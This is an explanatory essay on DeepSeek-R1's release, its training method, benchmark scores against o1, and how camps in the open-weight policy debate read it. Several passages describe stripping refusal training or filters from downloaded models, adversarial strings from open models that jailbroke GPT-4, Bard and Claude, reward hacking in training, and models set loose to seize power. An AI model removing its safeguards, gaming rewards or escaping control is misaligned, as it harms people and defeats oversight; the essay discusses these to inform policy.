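# DeepSeek-R1 as evidence in the dispute over open-weight AI models

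## Open-weight models and what was expected of them before January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On several tests it came close to o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had shown four months earlier. Anyone could download R1, whereas OpenAI only sold access to o1.

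People who worry about the risks of AI had been arguing since at least 2023 over whether companies should release the weights of their most capable models. R1 did not end the argument, because both sides cited it as support. Some took it as confirmation that open release spreads dangerous technology and speeds up its development. Others concluded that American companies cannot stop the spread by keeping their own models closed. Which side R1 supports more depends a good deal on what each had expected before its release.

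### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model turns input text into output text through a long series of calculations. The billions of learned numbers used in those calculations are its weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights repeatedly, over trillions of fragments of text, until the outputs meet the developer's objective. Training is the expensive part. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest version of Llama 2, its open model of July 2023. Running a 750-word prompt through the finished model cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Anyone who obtains the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

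The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers exchange text with the model through a website or a programming interface (an API). With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. Programmers usually mean more than this by "open source". A developer can publish weights and still hold back the training data, as DeepSeek did with R1, or attach conditions, as Meta did when its Llama 2 licence shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat an AI system as a stack of components, from computing power to labour, each of them more or less open, so the system as a whole can't simply be called open or closed. The weights still matter most for questions of danger, because a licence will not deter a criminal and the code that runs a downloaded model is easy to write. Seger and colleagues pointed out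 in 2023 that ChatGPT could produce this code.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to anyone else. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on data they choose, at a small fraction of the original cost, and share the altered copy. The developer sees none of this. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists privacy and the freedom to customise among the benefits of open weights, and the developer's loss of control and oversight among the risks. These benefits and risks largely come from the same facts, since the privacy that protects a hospital's patients can also hide a fraudster's use of the model.

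People who download a model's weights still need hardware to run it, however. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running DeepSeek V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, requires eight Nvidia H200 processors, which cost about $256,000, not including servers. Renting is cheaper, and much smaller models run on a personal computer. Publishing the weights of a very large model therefore makes it available immediately to companies, universities and governments, but more slowly or in reduced form to everyone else.

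Once a company releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them, because deleting the download page doesn't delete the copies people have already made. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved individually, but somebody leaked them to the public within a week. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central host to shut down. Released models are also hard to repair. Ordinary software updates usually give users something they want, but a safety update to a model tends to remove an ability, and Seger and colleagues observed that the people who most want that ability have every reason to keep the old version.

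Developers add safeguards to their models, but anyone who downloads a model can remove both common kinds. Filters are extra steps in the program that runs the model, and whoever runs the program can leave them out. With Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, deleting a single line of code was enough. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples until it declines requests such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. This adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, and it does not reliably erase the underlying knowledge. A user who has the weights can reverse this training by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. Seger and colleagues judged that a graduate-level course in machine learning would teach enough to do this, though experience helps when a training run goes wrong.

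Users can also bypass the safeguards on closed models, either with prompts known as jailbreaks or by fine-tuning the model through an API, which some developers sell. But a developer with an API can inspect the fine-tuning data, monitor the traffic and close the account. Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests, and the method also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

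NTIA proposed counting only marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to the risks from closed models, older tools such as search engines, and weights already in circulation. Seger and colleagues used a related idea from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, "counterfactual possession", which is the likelihood that an attacker would have gained the same ability anyway. Much of the dispute over R1 is about how much a release adds to existing risks. If attackers can download an equally capable foreign model for free, an American developer who withholds its weights denies them very little. NTIA cautioned, however, that having one unsafe model in circulation does not make it wise to release a second.

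### Three positions and the laws they fought over

Opponents of frontier open release would allow no open-weight model at the frontier, meaning among the most capable models at a given date. Ball (2025), a critic of the idea, recalled in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* prominent proposals from the safety community, written with US government funding, that would have banned such releases or let the federal government ban them. The ENFORCE Act came closest to making the idea federal law. By Ball's account, it would have given the Commerce Department power to stop the release of frontier open-weight models, and it was nearly included in the annual defence authorisation act in 2024.

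A second group, the threshold camp, accepts open release of models below some stated level of danger. Seger and colleagues, who belong to this camp, thought that open release had done more good than harm up to 2023, but that some models in the near future would be too risky to release, "at least initially", until society had built up defences. They deliberately avoided the word "frontier" because the frontier moves, and a model well behind it may still be capable of helping somebody build a weapon. They wanted developers to carry out risk assessments that cover what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and to release models gradually, with special access for vetted researchers. They wanted governments to enforce this when the stakes were high enough.

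Advocates of open-weight models hold that the benefits outweigh the risks, either now or in general. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* summarizes their case as faster innovation, less concentration of power, and transparency that helps outsiders check whether a model is safe. Advocates made this case most loudly against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The bill also covered open models, which provoked an intense backlash, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

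At the federal level, the advocates of open weights got most of what they wanted from NTIA, whose July 2024 report followed a public consultation that drew 332 comments. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to monitor open models and measure how long they took to match new abilities in closed models, since closed models would then give early warning of what open models would soon be able to do. The Open Technology Institute, a pro-openness programme at the think tank New America, welcomed the report the same day in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024). The report's reasoning is closer to the threshold camp's, however, because it keeps the idea of a threshold for restrictions and finds that nobody has yet shown a model to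 exceed it. When the Biden administration later put export controls on model weights, it exempted open ones.

### Forecasts on record before R1

Few people in this debate made predictions with a number and a date. Before January 2025, several did write down expectations that later events could contradict, at least in principle, though some were much easier to prove wrong than others.

In 2023 Seger and colleagues wrote that advances at the frontier "will nearly exclusively take place at frontier labs in leading nations". They reasoned that a frontier training run already cost $10–100 million in computing, that this would rise to $1–10 billion, and that most of the talent was in well-paid jobs at American companies. A new kind of ability that appeared first in a university group or a volunteer project would count against their prediction, but a Chinese company repeating an American advance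 a few months later would not clearly do so, because the prediction is about who makes an advance first and "leading nations" could well include China. They also recognized that matching an advance is easier than making it, and cited an estimate that the cost of matching GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had fallen from at least $4.6 million to $450,000 by September 2022.

That last observation is the starting point of Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, who published in November 2023 and gave it a simple formal model. A developer invests *i* dollars. The state of hardware turns the dollars into a number of computing operations, *f_h(i)*, and the state of the algorithms turns the operations into performance:

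*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Both functions improve with time. A given level of performance therefore gets cheaper every year, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance every year, which they call the performance effect. If an ability requires a certain level of performance, the biggest spender gets it first, then a company with less to spend, and eventually an individual with a modest budget. By then the biggest spender has reached a higher level of performance, so it stays ahead even as the ability spreads.

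The model allows for exceptions. If a task has a ceiling, as recognising handwritten digits does, the leader runs out of room to improve and the others draw level. If leaders raise their spending faster than everyone else, as they had been doing, the gap widens. And a developer that publishes its weights lets others skip the investment altogether. The model gives no timetable, but one of the paper's examples suggests a scale. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, so on that evidence a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget trails by about two years. Pilz and colleagues predicted that poorer developers would eventually catch up, but their model would have difficulty explaining a much poorer one that did so within months on tasks with no ceiling in sight. They also expected leading companies to go on hiding their algorithmic advances, which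 would then spread "only through leaks or parallel innovation".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, put far more weight on those hidden advances. Aschenbrenner's long essay Situational Awareness, posted in June 2024, forecast "far more divergence ahead", both between countries and between closed and open models. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) described it as useful but heavy on speculation. Aschenbrenner argued that open models had been decent because everybody published their research, but that the leading labs had stopped doing so and were now developing methods to go beyond training ever-larger models on internet text. These included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If American labs could keep these methods secret, Aschenbrenner expected them to be years ahead, with an advantage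 worth ten to a hundred times more computing power. Without the methods, China would stay "stuck at the data wall", the point at which more computing no longer helps because the useful text has run out.

The essay also warned that, under current security, "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) within 12 to 24 months. AGI here means AI that matches humans across the board. Together, the forecast and the warning are hard to refute. If Chinese labs fall behind, the forecast was right, and if they keep up, one can say that the secrets leaked. A Chinese lab that kept up by working out the method itself would be real evidence against Aschenbrenner, because guarding secrets would then have delayed Chinese labs far less than the essay supposed. A high score from a Chinese model therefore isn't enough to judge the forecast unless one knows how its developer got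 the method.

Aschenbrenner was probably not alone in expecting a long lead. Ball recalled that when OpenAI showed o1 in September 2024, many observers thought its method was years ahead of any foreign competitor's. But Ball wrote this a week after R1 came out, so it is weaker evidence of earlier expectations than Aschenbrenner's essay is.

In November 2024 TIME reported an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, which put the best open model about one year behind the best closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out. The analysis measured past delays, but if a one-year delay held, an open model would match o1 in about September 2025. A match many months earlier would count against a stable one-year delay, though a single model might be an outlier, or might match o1 on mathematics and code while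 trailing elsewhere.

NTIA had been vaguer in July 2024, when it expected open models to reach closed models' abilities "within months or years", a range that would fit almost any outcome. Other statements in the same report were easier to prove wrong. The agency thought that open weights were "unlikely to substantially impact the advanced foundation model industry", because so few organisations could afford the computing. An open release that forced the leading companies to change their prices or plans would count against that. On the foreign threat, the agency observed that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries, so it worried that China would build on American weights. A Chinese open model ahead of the American ones would reverse that situation.

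Advocates mainly forecast that open release would speed up innovation, but they didn't say when or by how much. The forecast is easier to check if innovation is divided, as Seger and colleagues did, into new applications of existing models, safety research, and progress in raw ability. They expected open release to help most with applications and much less with raw ability. The record up to 2024 fits those expectations fairly well. Just Security counts at least 100,000 models built on Meta's Llama series, and notes that advances in frontier ability had historically come from closed models and a great deal of computing. The advocates' stronger claim, that open release also speeds up progress in raw ability, would be supported by evidence that frontier developers used something from an open release to get further, sooner, than they would have without it.

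In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had biosecurity experts test its model and concluded that a language model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology. The company thought the effect was probably small at the time but liable to become real "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more", which means 2025 or 2026. Seger and colleagues quoted this forecast in support of their caution about open weights, since anybody can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. A year later NTIA still found no model, open or closed, that gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. If strong open models had circulated through 2026 without giving more help than the internet, the forecast would have been wrong. A lack of known attacks would be weaker evidence against it, because an attacker also needs materials, a laboratory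 and a motive, and may not get caught.

### Five questions to keep apart

People who cite R1 for or against open release often answer one of the following questions and draw a conclusion about another.

1. How large was the lead of closed models? This is a matter of dates and test scores, but one has to say which models count. In January 2025 OpenAI had already announced o3, the successor to o1, and had not yet released it. Measured against announced models, the lead was longer than against models that customers could use.

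2. Does withholding weights prevent rival models? It keeps others from running or altering that particular model. Whether it keeps them from training one as good is less obvious, and OpenAI had hidden o1's method as well as its weights, so R1 could bear on the value of either kind of secrecy.

3. Does an open release speed up other developers? Spread, in the sense of more people able to run or modify a model of a given ability, follows almost automatically from a download. Acceleration means that progress arrives earlier than it would have without the release, and to show it one needs some idea of what the other developers would have done anyway.

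4. Does open release lead to serious harm? Tests can show that a model will answer dangerous questions once somebody has removed its safeguards. It takes more to show that the answers helped anyone do something they could not otherwise have done. The threshold camp's whole position rests on noticing when that changes.

5. Will foreign developers keep releasing their weights whatever happens? NTIA warned in 2024 that if other capable countries did not restrict open weights, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". The "if" carries the argument. Should Chinese developers stop publishing once their own models become dangerous enough, or should Beijing make them stop, then what American companies do with their weights would matter a great deal more.

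## What DeepSeek released and how close it came to the best models

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of eight models. The two large ones were R1 and R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek had trained while developing R1. The other six were much smaller models from other companies, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text that R1 helped to produce. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". It released the models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them. It also told customers of its API that they could train their own models on R1's outputs.

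*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper released with the weights, set out the main steps of the training and described two approaches that had failed. OpenAI had published no comparable account of o1. Users could read R1's whole chain of thought, but only a summary of o1's.

DeepSeek did not release the training data or the training code. Hugging Face, whose website hosts R1's weights, soon started a project to rebuild the missing parts. It wrote in its post *Open-R1* that nobody outside DeepSeek knew how the company had put together its reasoning data or which training settings worked best. In September 2025, the journal *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which gave many of the settings, and DeepSeek posted samples of the data alongside it. A later edition of the original paper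 promises the full data set "to the public at xxx", where "xxx" is an unfilled placeholder for the address.

Anyone who wanted to train an equivalent model from scratch therefore had a good description of the method but had to find their own problems to train on, write their own code and, most importantly, supply their own base model.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the company had finished in December 2024. It has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek trained it to predict the next token in 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly Chinese and English. A model at this stage can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions or reason at length.

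DeepSeek then trained this base model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer could check. These included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically. In a fixed prompt, it instructed the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer.

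DeepSeek gave each output two rewards and added them with equal weight. The accuracy reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the reference answer or, for a program, whether it passed a set of tests. The format reward went to outputs that put the reasoning between the markers. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as the judge because of reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being right.

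The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes to the weights is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had published in 2024. The usual method, PPO, needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, explain that this second model is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the end of a long answer. GRPO does without it. The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares them with one another. If their rewards are *r_1* to *r_G*, the advantage of answer *i* is

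*A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)*

where *std* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared differences from the mean are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If all four answers also earn the format reward, the mean rises by the same amount as each reward, so the advantages stay the same.

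The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. To keep the changes small, it limits how much a single update can gain from shifting an answer's probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have received only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success on a hard question therefore counts for more than a routine success on an easy one. When all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This training can therefore improve only a model that already gets some answers right. DeepSeek first tried models of 7 and 16 billion weights, but they did not improve meaningfully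 on its main mathematics test because their longer answers became repetitive. It saw large gains only after moving to models of 32 billion weights and more.

R1-Zero's training used a group size of 16 and ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

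Guo and colleagues describe an "aha moment" in which the model interrupted a calculation to start again. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000. Around step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. It attributes a jump in both accuracy and length to that change, which may also have contributed to the spike. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was less surprised than DeepSeek's researchers. He argued in *On DeepSeek's r1* that a model's original training text is full of the usual ways of solving problems, so a model rewarded for right answers ought to pick them up. The paper partly supports this. Guo and colleagues note that V3-Base had seen a great deal of worked mathematics and code, and they conclude that base models already have considerable potential for reasoning. If so, the reinforcement learning mostly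 drew out and organised abilities V3-Base already had, and a developer without a comparable base model could not expect the same result from the same method.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, its answers were hard to read, and it did poorly on ordinary requests. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 from it in four stages.

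R1's training began with a few thousand examples, which the paper calls "cold-start data". R1-Zero wrote solutions to a varied set of problems, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. V3 then rewrote them in a more natural style, and human annotators checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples so that the next stage would start from a model whose reasoning was already readable.

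The second stage repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered performance in a test on a smaller model, but DeepSeek kept it for readability.

In the third stage, the new model generated several solutions to each problem in a larger set, and DeepSeek discarded the wrong ones. That left about 600,000 examples of successful reasoning. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions, some of them taken from the data it had used to turn V3-Base into a chatbot. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on all of the roughly 800,000 examples.

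The last round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general requests. The general requests had no answer to check against, so DeepSeek had to use neural networks to score outputs for helpfulness and safety. It used these networks only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use led to reward hacking.

R1 barely improved on R1-Zero in contest mathematics. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0% after training on the start-up examples, and the later stages raised it to 79.8%. R1 improved a great deal in competitive programming, where its rating rose from 1,444 to 2,029, and even more in general conversation. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. On a test of graduate-level science, the score fell from 75.8% to 71.5%.

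### Six small models from 800,000 samples

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It fine-tuned four Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and two Llama models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on any of the six, although it expected that doing so would improve them further.

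The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, not far below R1 itself. DeepSeek also trained the Qwen base model of the same size without using R1's outputs, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0%. Training the small model to copy R1's reasoning took less computation and produced better results.

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, above OpenAI's GPT-4o at 9.3% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 16.0%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not reasoning models, though Guo and colleagues present this result as a small model beating the best closed ones. The advantage also did not extend far beyond mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, the small model scored 33.8%, against 49.9% for GPT-4o and 65.0% for Claude.

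Distillation may matter as much to the dispute over open release as R1's own scores. Other developers could distil R1 without DeepSeek publishing the 800,000 samples, because anyone running the model could generate new ones, including the chain of thought, and the licence allowed it. OpenAI had denied other developers this material by hiding o1's chain of thought.

The small models also made R1's kind of reasoning available on ordinary hardware. According to posts that Mowshowitz collected, the 32-billion-parameter model would run on a high-end laptop. The developer Awni Hannun ran a compressed version of the full R1 on two Apple desktop processors, where it generated text faster than a person reads. This was far less equipment than the setup in DeepSeek's instructions for the full model, which uses sixteen of Nvidia's H800 data-centre processors. However, the compressed version stores each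 weight less precisely, which can reduce accuracy.

### The scores against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1. MATH-500 contains competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's, and GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level science questions. The Codeforces rating estimates how a model would rank among human competitors in programming contests. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, and the last two tests involve editing code and fixing bugs in real software projects. The table includes GPT-4o to show how much both reasoning models improved on an ordinary chatbot.

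| Test | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1 (December 2024) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 74.6% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.9% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 759 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SimpleQA | 38.2% | 47.0% | 30.1% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 16.0% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 38.8% | 48.9% | 49.2% |

R1 and OpenAI's o1 are practically level on the two mathematics tests and on Codeforces. An AIME paper has 15 questions, so R1's lead of 0.6 percentage points is less than a tenth of one question. R1 trails o1 by more on the science test, and on SimpleQA it scored below even GPT-4o. Their tie on fixing software faults is less impressive because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, beat both with 50.8%.

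DeepSeek ran its own tests on R1 but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China. The two companies may not have tested under identical conditions, so differences of a point or two mean little. The training data may also have included test questions. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, but conceded that its filter could not catch paraphrases.

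A newer exam mostly avoids that problem. On AIME 2025, which R1 could not have seen in training, R1 solved 75% of the problems (11.3 out of 15) and o1 solved 80% (12.0). R1 had been slightly ahead on the 2024 exam and was slightly behind on this one. That is about what one would expect if the two models were nearly equal in ability, or if R1 were slightly weaker and had benefited a little from familiar questions in 2024. In either case, R1 could not have scored this well just by memorising old exams.

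Human votes were consistent with the test results. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The adjustment tries to discount the effect of length and formatting. The ranking still measures what people prefer, and on a hard problem the answer they prefer may not be correct.

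### How the verdict changes with the comparison

OpenAI showed a preview of o1 in September 2024. By November DeepSeek had put a preview of its own model online, and *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that it performed about as well as o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. DeepSeek released R1's weights two months later, four months after the o1 preview and about five weeks after the December version of o1, which is the one in DeepSeek's table. Lockwood, in *deepseek r1*, lists R1's arrival within about a month of that version among the reasons the release mattered.

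However, OpenAI had already announced o3 in December, and some labs probably had unannounced models. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as saying it was safe to assume that almost every leading developer had at least an o1-level model internally. It also quotes a rumour that Google and Anthropic had models at least as good as o3. These are guesses, but public releases may understate how far ahead the closed developers were.

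Part of that lead became visible within two weeks. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the test, R1 scored 9.4% on it, the highest of any publicly available system at the time. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, which scored 13% on its highest setting. Three days later it released Deep Research, a product that combines o3 with web browsing and the ability to run programs. Deep Research scored 26.5%, nearly three times R1's score.

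That comparison exaggerates the difference between the underlying models, because Deep Research could look things up and run calculations, while R1 answered without tools. Deep Research was also available at first only to subscribers paying $200 a month, who were limited to 100 queries. The comparison with o3-mini is fairer, and the gap there was 3.6 percentage points. Still, R1's lack of tools was a limitation. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that R1 could not use search engines or calculators and was weak at producing the structured output that other software needs. They expected the next version to fix these problems.

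People who used both models also disagreed about whether R1 matched o1. Hugging Face rated R1 "as well or better than o1". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, wrote that R1 essentially replicated o1 with similar results. Mowshowitz, after reading the paper and many users' reports, judged it "still a notch below o1 in terms of quality of output", and further behind o3-mini, o3 and o1 Pro, a more expensive version of o1 that does more computing per answer. Second Thoughts described this as the early consensus. Ball, who used o1 for legal and policy questions, found R1 "quite subpar" for them.

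Some of this disagreement arose because people compared R1 with different versions of o1. Several of the enthusiastic results that Mowshowitz collected used the September preview, o1-preview. R1 averaged 67% on one user's private test, against 58% for o1-preview. On a planning test, R1 performed about as well as o1-preview at a twenty-first of the cost. Both results are consistent with the view that R1 fell short of the December version of o1.

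The rest mostly depends on the kind of task. One frequent commentator, who posts as Teortaxes, thought o1 was clearly ahead in long back-and-forth work, where R1 tended to mistake its own earlier reasoning for something the user had told it. Contest problems don't expose that weakness because they end after one answer. R1's style may also have helped it, since many users enjoyed its livelier writing and liked being able to read its reasoning. Individual trials are weak evidence in either direction. Mowshowitz gave R1 a game-theory puzzle that another user said it had solved, and it failed three times in a row.

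Mowshowitz's verdict seems better for general use, while "matched o1" is accurate for mathematics and short programming problems. DeepSeek's own table, read in full, is consistent with both.

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. A user could therefore have R1 attempt a problem many times for the price of one o1 answer and take the most common result. Majority voting over 64 attempts raised R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%. That many attempts would have cost more than a single o1 answer of similar length, and o1 would presumably have gained from voting too. But for someone with a fixed budget and a problem with a single checkable answer, R1 may well have been the stronger choice.

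### What "near-frontier" can fairly mean

R1 came closest to o1 on tasks that DeepSeek could reward automatically. A computer can check the answer to a contest problem or run a short program against tests, but it can't easily check a legal analysis. DeepSeek had also done little reinforcement learning on larger software projects because each evaluation took too long. Recall of obscure facts presumably depends more on the base model than on training in reasoning. "Near-frontier" is therefore a fair description of R1's mathematics and competitive programming, but it somewhat overstates the model's overall abilities.

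At the end of January 2025, R1 was near the frontier of released models, but not of announced ones, which included o3. According to Second Thoughts, it was by a fair margin the most capable model whose weights anyone could download. DeepSeek had matched o1 soon after its release, but that did not mean it could match o1's successors as quickly. Amodei argued that reasoning models were at an early stage, when even a modest amount of reinforcement learning brought large gains, so several companies with strong base models could produce one. He expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as the leading developers scaled up.

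## How each camp read the release

The people who argued over R1 in its first weeks mostly agreed that a Chinese company had come close to o1 within months and that anyone could download the model. They disagreed about what this meant for AI safety, but the safety community and its critics did not form two clear sides. Some of the bluntest warnings against relying on an American lead came from safety researchers.

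### Fears confirmed

Mowshowitz, who rated R1 a notch below o1, is one of the opponents of frontier open release. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Turning a strong base model into a reasoning model costs a few million dollars, which many organisations can afford.
2. A developer that releases a strong base model therefore also releases, in effect, the reasoning model that somebody can make from it.
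3. Anyone who has the weights can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can take the weights back.
4. Among all the people who download a sufficiently capable model, some will use it for attacks, set it loose, or tell it to seize power.
5. So releasing the weights of a sufficiently capable base model is unsafe, even if the model looks harmless on the day.

Points 1 and 2 came from R1, while points 3 and 4 were familiar before 2025. DeepSeek had not yet published the cost of getting from V3 to R1, so Mowshowitz asked Claude, which estimated $2–3 million in computing. For Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, the guess was $4–6 million, or possibly double that. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but the argument would hold even at ten times the price, because many companies and most governments could still pay.

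The second point holds only for good base models, since DeepSeek's method had done little for its smaller ones. But the dispute is about good base models, and R1 complicated the threshold camp's position too. Seger and colleagues had wanted developers to test what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning. After R1, testers also had to consider what a few million dollars of reinforcement learning might add. V3's base model improved so much in that training that a regulator who tested it beforehand would have learned very little about what its weights would soon make possible.

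Mowshowitz did not claim that R1 itself was dangerous, and guessed that society could cope with whatever harm it caused. The fourth point is about later models, which he expected DeepSeek to keep releasing because the company had said it aimed to release the weights of AGI and the Chinese authorities did not seem to understand what DeepSeek had built.

Mowshowitz also worried that, even without criminal misuse, people could gradually lose control to AI. If everyone can run very capable AI systems, anyone who hands decisions over to them gains an advantage, and everyone else has to follow or lose out. Eventually people control very little, even though nobody wanted that outcome. This is only partly an argument against open weights, since closed developers competing for customers would create much of the same pressure. But open release removes the chance to slow the process down later, because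 a government that could order five companies to stop can't do the same with everyone who has a copy.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 397* that R1 made AI proliferation "guaranteed". He thought people were overlooking DeepSeek's use of distillation, which gave other models reasoning ability by training them on 800,000 samples. Before R1, somebody who wanted to control this technology could try to control chips and electricity, and OpenAI could keep o1's reasoning hidden. If fewer than a million samples are enough to pass the ability on, control also has to cover every website that serves a reasoning model. Because anyone could download R1 and generate the samples, Clark wrote that "all these forms of control have become moot".

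"Moot" seems right for hiding reasoning at the level of o1, but too strong for the rest. Copying R1's reasoning can bring other models up towards R1's level, as it did for DeepSeek's small ones, but not up to o3's, so a developer can still keep rivals from copying a better model's reasoning by hiding it. Chips also still matter for training the base model and for serving millions of users.

Clark drew no conclusion about whether companies should release weights, and he congratulated DeepSeek on its boldness. Opponents of open release can cite his passage on the ratchet to show the damage DeepSeek did, while advocates can cite it to show that OpenAI's secrecy no longer achieves much.

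Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who chaired the International AI Safety Report, worried more about developers than users. He told the Guardian in late January 2025 that R1 meant a closer race, which is usually bad for safety. A company can take more care when it believes it is well ahead, but if it sees a rival catching up, it feels it has to speed up and may give safety less attention.

This argument depends on the leader using a comfortable lead to be careful. It also has little to do with open weights as such. If DeepSeek had kept R1 closed and sold access at the same low price, OpenAI would have had nearly as much reason to hurry. Releasing the weights adds to the pressure mainly by helping other companies compete.

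### Withholding is not enough

Ball, who was then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is outside the safety community. Ball argued that the step from a chatbot to a reasoning model was an algorithm, which is a form of knowledge, and that finding it at this early stage took a good team looking for it rather than enormous computing power. Because such discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized", Ball was not surprised that DeepSeek had found something similar to OpenAI's method. Ball also argued that America should compete in open models, where Meta was its only frontier company, because they could become a source of soft power as well as bringing the usual benefits for privacy and research.

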